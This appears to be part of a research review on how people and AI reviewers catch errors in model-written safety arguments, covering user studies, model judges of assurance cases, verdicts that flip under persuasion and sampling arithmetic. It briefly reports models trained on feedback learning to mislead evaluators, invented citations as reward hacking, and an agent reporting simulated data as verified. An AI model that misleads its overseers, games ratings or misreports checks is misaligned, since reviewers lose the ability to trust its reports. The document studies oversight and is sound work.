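Some forms of shortening keep the original text available. Hirsch and colleagues changed AI-Q so that its orchestrator received passages copied from the sources instead of another agent's notes. The share of citations that supported their claims rose from 87.6 to 94.1 per cent, and the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent, with no real change in the quality of the reports. The second gain could be due to chance, because the averages have standard errors of about four points. *ReasoningLens* (2026) presents traces of tens of thousands of tokens as an interactive graph with several layers of detail, and uses agents to look for errors. A reader can start with the outline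 and open the parts that matter, such as the step where the author model decided that the exercises were realistic enough.

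## How well do people catch errors in model-written arguments?

Opening the right part of a trace helps a reviewer only if they can tell whether it contains a mistake. Researchers have mostly tested this skill on students and members of the public, using short texts whose errors the researchers already knew.

### Judging answers without the means to check them

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted participants who could follow an explanation but could not easily check the answer themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

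The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the problem and the answer. The others also saw R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and explanations afterwards. The false-trust rate is the share of the answers participants accepted that were actually wrong:

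| What participants saw | False trust | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3% | 54.2% | 60.4% | 53.8% |
| Explanation of why it was right | 43.9% | 58.0% | 74.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 51.0% | 66.0% | 56.2% |
| Full trace | 41.9% | 54.0% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 40.9% | 46.9% | 67.7% | 60.4% |

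Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures only partly support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, but the trace left it unchanged and raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points. The researchers favour the two-sided explanation because they say it was the only kind that improved both rates, but their table shows that the summary also improved both, by less.

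Each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements and has a standard error of about five points, so even the 11-point gap between the one-sided and two-sided explanations could be due to chance. The evidence that nobody did well is much clearer. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the best groups reached 60.4 per cent when offered a bonus for accuracy.

Participants also said whether the text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided explanations, which a different model wrote, but for only 56.5 per cent of the traces, which the answering model wrote. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly, compared with 35.6 per cent accepted and 66.7 per cent judged correctly when they found it unhelpful. These results suggest that feeling they understand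 an argument is a poor reason for reviewers to accept it.

### Measuring whether an explanation helps

The share of correct judgements can mislead when most answers are right, because a reader who accepts everything will score well. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure that avoids this. A reader first judges each answer without its justification, meaning the reasoning or explanation that the model shows with it. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the reader accepted it. The researchers then find the share of each group that a reader judges correctly with the justification, and average the four shares:

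*v* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) / 4.

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every judgement was correct. In this invented example, a model gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. One set of justifications is so smooth that the reader accepts every answer. The other makes errors easier to see but also leads the reader to doubt some right answers.

| Group | Answers | Judged correctly with smooth justifications | Judged correctly with revealing justifications |
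|---|---|---|---|
| *v*₁: wrong, accepted at first | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| *v*₂: wrong, rejected at first | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| *v*₃: right, rejected at first | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| *v*₄: right, accepted at first | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| All answers | 100 | 90 | 88 |
| *v* | | 0.5 | 0.74 |

The smooth justifications win on total correct judgements, but a reviewer who relied on them would catch no errors at all.

Zhu and colleagues used three language models as stand-in readers to score answers to maths and factual questions, and rewrote the justifications in several ways without changing the answers. Numbered steps, a more formal style and simpler language had mixed effects, and all three lowered the score on school arithmetic for every model tested. Adding hedges to the models' least confident answers usually raised the score by less than 0.02, because the models' confidence often did not indicate which answers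 were wrong.

Two methods worked, each on one kind of question. For maths, a model compared the response with several other attempts at the same problem, then rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 but gave no consistent gain on factual questions. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim separately, and the rewritten justification marked the claims that failed, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. Both methods added information that the original justification lacked. This suggests that polishing the deployment argument would do little to help its reviewer, but a note that a second analyst had reached a different view of the exercises could help.

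The evidence from people is more limited. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a maths and reading test judged 83.6 per cent of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9 per cent with one. With about 150 judgements in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance. The students could evidently solve many of the problems themselves, so the justifications were of little help. They saw the models' ordinary justifications, not rewritten ones, so the evidence that rewriting helps comes from models acting as judges.

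### Training on approval

Developers commonly train models on people's ratings or preferences, which rewards answers that look good to the rater. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained on human feedback can learn to mislead their evaluators even though nobody trains them to. Wen and colleagues also found that a detector built to catch deliberate deception did not work on this unintended kind.

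*RLHS* (2025) later proposed a remedy, showing evaluators the simulated consequences of a model's advice before they rate it. Zhu and colleagues looked for the same effect in two small open models and found that accuracy rose sharply during training while the verifiability score hardly moved. In one of them, preference training made wrong answers harder to spot. Of the wrong arithmetic answers that the stand-in readers had first accepted, the share they recognised as wrong after reading the justification fell from 71.7 to 60.2 per cent.

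*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* explains why invented references are an obvious case of reward hacking. Raters can tell an invented reference from a real one only by checking it, and they tend to skip that time-consuming step. A reviewer should therefore give a model-written argument no credit for a reference until someone has opened it.

### The errors that readers miss

Readers find some kinds of error much more easily than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 crowd workers one picture with a short scenario, a model's moral verdict on it and the reasoning behind the verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error:

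| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as readers of sound reasoning did. According to an automatic judge, missing steps were also the most common fault in six models' unaltered reasoning.

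Readers also reported errors less often when the wording was more confident. They reported an error in 50.4 per cent of cases when the reasoning was hedged, 47.0 per cent when it was neutral and 40.5 per cent when it was confident. These averages appear to cover both sound and faulty reasoning, so confident wording may have led readers to raise fewer false alarms as well as to miss some errors.

The invented summary of Step 2 in the deployment argument had both problems, omitting two caveats and dropping a "probably". Park and colleagues point out that some of their readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to state, which would make the detection rate for omissions look worse than it is. A safety reviewer may likewise not raise an obvious objection, assuming that the developer has dealt with it somewhere else.

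The layout of an argument may also affect how well readers check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people short solutions by GPT-5 in six formats, some with a planted error. With plain step-by-step text, readers found the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7 per cent of correct solutions. With the most popular format, which set out a plan and then carried it out, those figures were 57.1 and 19.2 per cent.

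Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the percentages are based on few judgements. The solutions averaged about four steps, short enough to read easily from start to finish as plain text. The results are a reason not to choose a format based on reviewers' preferences, but they do not show that plain prose would work better than a structured safety case with hundreds of claims.

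### What readers do with long traces

*When the Chain Breaks* surveyed nine experienced users, who looked for the errors in an example trace. Some judged the initial plan, some focused on the main assumptions and results, and some looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Several lost track of which premise supported which conclusion when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Participants checked claims by searching the web or comparing them with what they already knew.

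The researchers then built a tool that marks suspected errors and draws lines from each step to the steps that depend on it. Sixteen people tried it on two traces. One was a 97-step maths solution with a wrong answer, which a mathematics student traced to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. The other was about a baseball player's record. A participant noticed that the model had first given a statistic with the words "I'm not sure" and later treated it as established, so someone who read only the later steps would not have known about the doubt.

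Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the study did not compare how many errors people found with and without it. In a separate test, the automatic checks behind the tool's marks caught about 80 per cent of the errors, but about seven in ten of the steps they flagged contained no error. A reader who trusted the marks would therefore reject a lot of good reasoning.

### Reading the evidence and writing down reasons

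Readers seem to do better when they can look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online participants saw eight factual claims, each with an AI system's verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use each verdict or do more research, and in every condition they could open two source documents on the same screen.

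One group saw an explanation of the verdict, which quoted or summarised the documents, and used wrong verdicts 39.5 per cent of the time. Another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, based on passages that agreed or conflicted, and used wrong verdicts 32.1 per cent of the time. The third saw only the verdict and the percentage, and used wrong verdicts 35.5 per cent of the time. The differences were not statistically significant. Participants used right verdicts 73.4 per cent of the time.

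The explanations did not noticeably increase reliance on wrong advice, although explanations had done so in some earlier studies. Warren and colleagues think access to the documents made the difference, but their design cannot confirm this because every group had access. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies people followed links to outside sources only 10 to 28 per cent of the time.

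However, participants given explanations were less likely to open all the documents, with 55 and 57 per cent doing so in the groups with explanations, compared with 83 per cent in the group without them. Some participants also treated figures as a sign of reliability, although they did not know where the documents came from.

Another approach is to make readers explain their decisions. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment on this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another drew an illogical conclusion from possible results. In the main comparison, 64 students had to write a brief reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion, while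 65 only had to accept or reject it.

| | Choice only | Choice with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |

Requiring students to write a reason for accepting advice reduced acceptance of all four kinds of flaw without making them more suspicious of good advice. Many of the reasons were shallow. A student who accepted the fictitious theory wrote "extra evidence always nice", and others gave reasons such as "worth adding". Students who had to write reasons took longer, so the extra time may have helped more than the writing. A reviewing body could easily ask reviewers for one written reason for each step they accept that the argument depends on, but the 41 per cent acceptance rate shows that many flaws would still get through.

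### Starting from an AI draft

In all these experiments, readers judged material they were given. Safety engineers also have to think of hazards that nobody has written down, and an AI draft may make that harder. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that it does, using a mathematical model but no experiment, and calls for controlled studies to measure the quantities in the model.

Siddique identifies four ways an AI-written draft could narrow an engineer's thinking. The draft's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to imagine. Checking what is on the list leaves less time to look for what is missing. Engineers doubt their own findings when the AI did not report them. Managers see how fast the draft appeared and shorten the schedule.

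He illustrates the combined effect with an engineer who would find 85 per cent of the hazards alone and an AI system that finds 65 per cent. In the example, the draft leaves 80 per cent of the possible hazards in view, 30 per cent of the effort goes into looking for new ones, the engineer keeps 70 per cent of the findings that the AI lacked, and the schedule shrinks to 60 per cent. Siddique multiplies these factors, so the engineer's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed is

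0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.086.

Together, the engineer and the AI find about 68 per cent of the hazards (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086), fewer than the engineer would have found alone. Siddique writes that the AI would have to find at least 74 per cent to avoid this loss, but his formula gives about 84 per cent.

The result depends on the chosen values, which he describes as illustrative. If the factors were instead 0.95, 0.8 and 0.95, with no cut in the schedule, the same formula would give about 86 per cent, slightly better than the engineer alone. Whether an AI draft does harm therefore has to be measured and cannot be determined from the model. The example also assumes that 30 per cent of the effort yields 30 per cent of the ability, although an engineer may think of the most important missing hazards in the first hour.

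Siddique prefers two other arrangements. If the engineer works first and then asks the AI what is missing, his illustrative figures give 90 per cent. If three engineers and the AI work separately and combine their lists, the figures give 88 per cent. The same formula gives 84 per cent with one engineer. Changing the order of work is easier than adding engineers. A reviewer of the deployment argument could spend an hour listing defeaters for Step 2 before opening the author model's draft, then compare the two lists.

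### From lay readers to expert reviewers

Safety reviewers differ from these participants in knowledge, time and motive. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 people who use language models, reports that participants often checked output that mattered to them professionally or personally but usually accepted answers to everyday questions. Palod and colleagues expected participants to take about 20 minutes over eight problems, while the team that reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming case spent about four person-months on one argument. The low detection rates in these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how often an expert team would catch an error.

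Expertise helps most when the reader can work out the answer independently. Among participants in the study by Palod and colleagues who said they already knew how to solve a problem, those who saw only the answer judged 80.0 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 63.6 per cent for those who also saw the trace. These subgroups are small and self-selected, so the gap may not be real. No specialist can work out Step 2 of the deployment argument independently, so an expert judging it is closer to the high-school graduates than their qualifications suggest.

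Experts may also disagree about what the error is. The physicists and the models debating the same solutions agreed on the faulty step only about half the time. Professional experience does not remove the tendency to follow an AI system. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability.

Findings about which kinds of error are harder to catch probably apply to safety arguments better than the measured detection rates do. An omission gives any reader less to notice than a contradiction does, and it is easier to miss in a longer argument. A regulator could measure how often its own reviewers miss errors by giving them a mix of old safety arguments, some with one important caveat removed.

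## How well do other models catch the errors?

A regulator could give a model reviewer the same mix of arguments and count how many faulty ones it flags and how many good ones it passes. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had models review safety cases without such a test, because proprietary and security concerns keep expert reviews of real cases private.

### Models as reviewers of safety cases

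Yu and colleagues used four assurance cases that people had written. They covered a car's lane management system, part of Baidu's self-driving software, a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, and an instant-messaging server. All four used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way to draw an argument as a tree of claims, reasons and evidence. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed each case against the four criteria in the GSN standard:

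- **Comprehension:** can a reader trace each claim to its evidence?
- **Well-formedness:** is the argument free of circular reasoning and unsupported claims?
- **Expressive sufficiency:** is the argument complete and clear enough to understand?
- **Criticism and defeat:** do the premises together justify the conclusion, or do defeaters undermine it?

With three prompt styles and five repeats, this produced 960 reviews. One co-author rated them all from 1 (best) to 5 for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, following guidelines agreed with a senior colleague. The ratings are one person's opinion and do not measure how often the models agreed with experts or what share of the faults they found.

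The models' average ratings depended heavily on the instructions. They ranged from 2.9 to 3.6 when the prompt only described the criterion, and from 1.95 (DeepSeek-R1) to 2.53 (Gemini) when it included step-by-step instructions and an example review. But the reviews were more informative than useful. Even with the fullest prompt, usefulness was rated between 3.0 and 3.55 on criticism and defeat, which matter most to a safety decision.

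The models also scored the safety cases themselves. Their average scores were similar, but they agreed poorly on individual cases. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. This may be partly because there were only four cases and most scores were in the middle of the scale, which left little difference between cases for the models to agree on.

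The pump's safety case used the label G3 for two claims. The claim that the pump mitigates overinfusion had nothing beneath it, while the claim that it mitigates underinfusion had evidence. DeepSeek-R1 spotted the unsupported claim and suggested suitable evidence, but Gemini wrongly reported that both lacked support. All four models sometimes missed unsupported claims. They generally found at least half of the duplicated labels, but did not reliably find all of them. They also criticised the cases for relying on outside documents, which the researchers had not given them.

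Yu and colleagues conclude that people must still refine the models' reviews. Far stronger models have appeared since and may make fewer of these mistakes, but they would not remove the need for an answer key.

In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) asked a different question, whether a program can tell model-written assurance cases from human ones. They collected 46 human cases and 217 written by GPT-4o, and trained graph neural networks, which learn from the links between statements and their wording. The best networks classified about 97 per cent of the test cases correctly. Always answering "model-written" would have scored 85 per cent, because 61 of the 72 test cases were model-written.

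Two features of the data make even that gain hard to interpret. Of the human cases, 39 came from a single drone project that used a different format, so a network could have learned to recognise the project. The original GPT-4o cases also had no recorded links, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add them afterwards. These links matched the human versions poorly, scoring 0.18 and 0.50 out of 1 on the two datasets. This gives some reason to check whether each piece of evidence in a model-written case supports the claim above it. Ikhwantri and Marijan stress that their method does not assess quality, and suggest using it to pick out cases for closer human inspection.

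### NASA's objection and the tool builders' reply

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman found 14 papers and theses that proposed using language models to write arguments, suggest defeaters or translate arguments into formal logic. Only eight described a test of how well this worked.

In some tests, models answered questions about the notation, such as how many elements a goal structure has. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in online manuals, and that knowing a notation is different from being able to argue in it. Other tests checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and fully matched more than half of the defeaters people had written. The published examples predated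 the models' training data, so a model might have been repeating what it had read. They were also small academic examples that left out much of what real safety work requires. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence that this ability extends to full safety arguments in any field.

They also argue that the tools could make safety worse. Supervising a model differs from writing an argument, and nobody has established how well people do it. Most of the effort in a safety argument goes into thinking, so a tool that writes the text may save little money and may lead engineers to think less. They would also compare the tools with cheaper help, such as a checklist of common defeaters. They would call the tools "experimental" until researchers have studied these questions.

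Tool builders reply that some uses are much safer than others. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, presents a tool that only suggests defeaters, which engineers then accept or reject. If the model invents a problem, he argues, it creates "false doubt rather than false confidence", and the engineers lose some time. Three reviewers assessed 171 of the tool's defeaters, and eight practitioners tried it while developing safety cases:

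| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Suggested defeaters that practitioners added to their cases | about 32% |
| Defeaters that gave concrete details of what was wrong, where and why | about 52% |
| Defeaters with errors too serious to repair | about 5% |
| Defeaters in the user study that only people found | about 23% |
| Defeaters in the user study that only the model found | about 30% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the tool, since people and the model each found problems that the other missed. But Viger's argument covers only the defeaters that the model suggests. An engineer who reads a long list of plausible defeaters may stop looking for others, which could bring back the false confidence that Siddique warns about. Viger says the tool should support engineers' own search, not replace it, and practitioners found it especially useful as a check after a first pass. His results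 do not show whether practitioners ended up with better safety cases than they would have with a checklist.

In a direct reply to the NASA report, Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, says models can draft compliance documents "so long as we constrain them to verifiable sources". That constraint would help against invented evidence, but it would not establish that real evidence supports the claim. Step 2 of the deployment argument, for example, could cite real test results and still be wrong.

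Bloomfield (2025) writes in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* that engineers should justify using AI for now, but may in future have to justify not using it. He also distinguishes the struggle that makes a safety case good from the struggle people overcome to produce one. A tool that removed the first kind would do the harm Graydon and Lehman fear.

### Lenient scores

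A model reviewer can fail by being too generous. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, measured this on descriptions of how a household robot might hurt someone, which are an ingredient of a safety case. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the scenarios in three ways: from a plain prompt, from a prompt that told it to reason through the physics, and with the ARGOS method, which supplies facts about the people and objects involved. Gemini 3 Pro scored them from 1 to 10. Three people with technical backgrounds in safety-critical systems scored 108 of them without knowing which method had produced each one. In the table, the model's average comes first and the human average second:

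| How the scenarios were written | Physically realistic | Reveals rare risks | Useful for writing safety requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 8.9 / 7.0 | 6.2 / 6.4 | 7.2 / 6.5 |
| Reasoning prompt | 8.8 / 7.3 | 6.7 / 5.3 | 7.5 / 5.5 |
| ARGOS | 9.5 / 7.9 | 8.6 / 7.3 | 8.9 / 7.3 |

Chen and colleagues describe Gemini's scores as about 1.5 points too high, and the nine gaps in the table average 1.3. The gaps range from −0.2 to 2.0, so a reviewer can't correct the scores by subtracting a constant. The largest gap is for the scenarios from the reasoning prompt, which were orderly but repetitive. One about a robot delivering hot water mentioned the risk of slipping six times. The human reviewers called such text "Correct Nonsense" and marked it down, while Gemini did not. An author model's fluent paragraph about the realism of the exercises could get the same undeserved credit from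 a model reviewer.

If a developer had required an average score of at least 7 for usefulness in writing requirements, all three methods would have passed with Gemini as the judge, but only ARGOS would have passed with the human reviewers. Gemini also rated ARGOS best on every measure, as the human reviewers did. A lenient model reviewer can therefore help compare drafts when one is clearly better, but its scores are a poor basis for deciding whether a draft is good enough. The human scores were also opinions, and individual scores varied widely.

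### Verdicts that change under pressure

A verdict is worth less if the model would abandon it when challenged. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on judgments such as whether a response was safe, or whether a text was toxic or written by an AI. The researchers recorded each model's first verdict on items chosen to be borderline, then tried to change it.

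The researchers repeated the question, added a string of random characters to the instructions, and presented two opposing arguments in both orders. On average, these variations changed only 2 to 9 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model. The researchers did not test paraphrases because a small change in a policy's wording can change its meaning, so these results do not show that verdicts stay the same after rewording.

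Challenges had a much larger effect. The four scripted challenges were mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority, and a false claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed. The false consensus was the most effective opening challenge. Repeating it over ten turns changed between 25 and 71 per cent of yes-or-no verdicts, depending on the task. When another model wrote the challenges and adapted them to the conversation, 64 to 79 per cent changed. By a separate average in the paper, about half of all verdicts had changed by the tenth turn of these adaptive challenges.

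A model's consistency when asked again is a poor predictor of how it will respond to a challenge. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the nine models under repetition, changing 2 per cent of its verdicts, but it changed 44 per cent under sustained pressure.

Where a correct answer was available, 56 to 63 per cent of the changes in verdict under scripted challenges moved away from it, as did 70 per cent when a model wrote the challenges. This is partly arithmetic, because a yes-or-no verdict can only become wrong if it was right to begin with. A judge that is right 60 per cent of the time and changes its mind at random will make 60 per cent of its changes in the wrong direction. The scripted challenges may therefore have been no better than random at picking out mistakes. A reviewer who sees a model withdraw an objection should not assume that the second verdict is better considered.

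Scripted challenges changed more verdicts because the items were borderline. On an unfiltered sample from one safety dataset, the share of verdicts they changed was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the persuader model was about as successful as before. Safety arguments are probably more like the borderline items, since a reviewer rarely needs help with an obvious case.

Most model reviewers give one verdict and never receive a reply, but in a safety review the developer normally answers objections, possibly with help from a model that writes persuasively. If a model reviewer objects to Step 2 and the developer replies that its experts are satisfied, the objection should stand, because the reply contains no new evidence about the exercises. A reviewing body could keep the first verdict on file and accept a change only when the model reviewer cites new evidence that justifies it.

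The researchers also found an easy way to predict which verdicts would be unstable, which was to count how many of the nine models agreed on an item before any pressure was applied. The smaller the majority, the more often verdicts on that item changed later. This count predicted instability better than asking one model repeatedly. A split between models on Step 2 would therefore be a good reason to refer that step to a person.

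### Shared information and shared blind spots

Agreement between models is less informative, because they can agree on a mistake. Suppose that two model reviewers each miss 30 per cent of faulty arguments. If *r* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same faulty argument is

0.3² + *r* × 0.3 × 0.7.

If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of errors, both miss the same error 9 per cent of the time when their misses are unrelated. This rises to 19.5 per cent when the correlation between their misses (*r*) is 0.5, and to 30 per cent when *r* is 1, at which point the second reviewer adds nothing. Misses can be related because the models are alike or because they read the same text.

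Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents working mainly on research questions, and traced each failure to the earliest error that led to it. This error typically came about a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72 per cent), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88 per cent), an agent received that evidence but did not act on it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

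An agent or tool raised an alarm in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief.

Wang and colleagues chose only failed runs, so the 88 per cent doesn't measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. Their sample would leave out runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and recovered. Claude did the labelling with no human check, and it read each run to the end, which makes early warnings easier to recognise. In 59 per cent of the runs that had an earlier human label for the decisive mistake, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that label. The runs were also fairly short, with medians of 33 and 9 steps in the two main groups.

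In ten runs, the manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so an agent checking the team's answer could approve a good solution to the wrong problem. Similarly, if model reviewers work from the author model's summary of the test logs, and that summary leaves out the failed check on the exercises, every reviewer will miss the failure, however capable they are.

**A different model.** The evidence that a different model makes an independent reviewer is mixed. Gemini was lenient in the ARGOS study even though another company's model had written the scenarios, and in the experiment with false certificates all seven reviewers, from several companies, were misled in the same direction. *Jagged Judges* offers some support for choosing a reviewer from another company. It gives the share of verdicts that three persuader models managed to change:

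| Persuader | Judge is the same model | Judge is from the same company | Judge is from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 62% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 72% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 19% | 55% | 36% |

All three persuaders were more successful with other models from their own company than with models from other companies. But the two groups contain different judges, and some judges are easier for any model to persuade. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only other Claude model in the test, changed its verdicts more often than all but one of the nine judges.

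Whether two models come from the same company is also only a rough guide to how alike they are. The researchers compared which kinds of challenge worked on each model. The profiles of Grok 4.1 Reasoning and GPT-5.2, which come from different companies, had a correlation of 0.86, compared with only 0.32 for the two Gemini models. These figures measure similarity in how models respond to pressure, and two models with similar profiles may still make different mistakes when they first read an argument.

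Giving the model reviewer more evidence to read has better support. In Mohammadi's customer-service test, the same model went from guessing to catching every fault of four types once it could read each step of the run and was told to check them. Wang and colleagues, citing two earlier papers, say that a verifier with only the worker's information adds little. They estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74 per cent of their failed runs. That estimate comes from reading the runs, not from rerunning them with such a judge. Claude reviewed Anthropic's risk report using internal documents as well as the draft, and found omissions that the draft alone would not have revealed.

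By the same kind of estimate, agents could have caught the error in 43 per cent of the failed runs by checking their beliefs against the outside world before acting, for example by reopening a web page or querying a database. The most direct remedy was most often a rule that agents may not store a claim without a source, mainly because a quarter of the errors began with an agent inventing a fact or a check. For the deployment argument, a model reviewer with access to the test logs could look up whether the testers really repeated the exercises after further training. It would still have to notice that the answer matters, which the agents in most of these failed runs did not.

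## How much does checking only part of an argument prove?

Checking every fact in an argument against the original records takes time, so reviewers check some steps and accept the rest. If they find no errors, how much that proves depends on how many steps they checked, how they chose them and how often they miss errors.

### Random checks

Suppose that a share *e* of an argument's steps is wrong, and that a reviewer picks steps at random and always recognises an error. Each check has a chance of 1 − *e* of landing on a correct step. The chance that *k* checks find at least one error is therefore

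1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ.

If 5 per cent of the steps are wrong, checking 20 steps finds an error 64 per cent of the time, and checking 59 finds one 95 per cent of the time. At this error rate, 59 checks work about as well on an argument of 10,000 steps as on one of 1,000.

Random checking is a good way to detect careless work throughout an argument, but it is much less likely to find a single decisive error. If one step in 200 is fatally wrong, checking 20 steps at random finds it only 10 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of finding it requires checking 190.

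A clean random sample, one with no errors, also limits how common errors are likely to be. If 10 per cent of a large set of items were bad, a random sample of 30 would contain no bad items only about 4 per cent of the time. Finding no errors in 30 items therefore supports an error rate below roughly 10 per cent, with about 95 per cent confidence. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean items support a rate below 3/*n*.

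A clean sample limits how many problems there are likely to be only in the set it was drawn from. When Anthropic's staff read 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, they learned little about the millions of transcripts that Sonnet 5 had not flagged. Even if 34 of the 378 had been harmful, a random sample of 30 would have missed them all about one time in twenty. A sample of an argument's written steps also can't include an assumption that nobody wrote down.

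### Reviewers who make mistakes

If 5 per cent of an argument's steps are wrong, a reviewer who recognises every wrong step needs to check 59 random steps for a 95 per cent chance of finding an error, and one who recognises only 60 per cent of wrong steps needs to check 99.

The same problem affects a verdict on a whole argument. In this illustrative split of 2,000 arguments, 45 per cent are faulty, and the reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.67:

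| | Faulty | Good | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arguments | 900 | 1,100 | 45% |
| Passed | 360 | 737 | 33% |
| Flagged | 540 | 363 | 60% |

A pass lowers the chance of a fault from 45 to about 33 per cent, because it multiplies the odds of a fault by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which is about 0.6 here. For one pass to lower the chance to 5 per cent, a reviewer with the same specificity would need a sensitivity of about 0.96.

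The invented figures are close to those Yeadon and colleagues measured when model reviewers checked physics solutions without having the answer. The best reviewer, Fable 5, had a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.96. After a pass from a reviewer that accurate, there would still be a 19 per cent chance of a fault.

If two reviewers each miss 40 per cent of faulty arguments and their errors are independent, both will miss the same faulty argument 16 per cent of the time. In the table's example, passes from two fully independent reviewers would lower the chance of a fault to 23 per cent. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the chance stays at 33 per cent, and consulting more such reviewers would not lower it.

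### Long chains of steps

An argument may need every step to hold. If it has 100 independent steps and each is 99 per cent reliable, all of them hold only 37 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance that all hold, each step would have to be about 99.95 per cent reliable.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found this problem in a small part of a safety case similar to the deployment argument. That part had only seven components, but each needed 99.3 per cent confidence for the part as a whole to reach 95 per cent. They doubted that anyone could justify such confidence in judgements about uncertain future events, and expected a full safety case to be even harder.

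Multiplying is not always the right calculation, however. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, compare several ways to combine the same three supporting claims, which have confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

| How the claims support the conclusion | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| All three must hold, worst case | 0.55 |
| All three must hold, independent | 0.61 |
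| Each covers the same doubts as the others | 0.90 |
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | 0.997 |

A reviewer who knows only the three numbers could arrive at almost any probability between an even chance and near certainty. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the two calculations that require every claim to hold. They now reserve these for special cases, because the results fall as arguments get larger and depend little on how the argument works.

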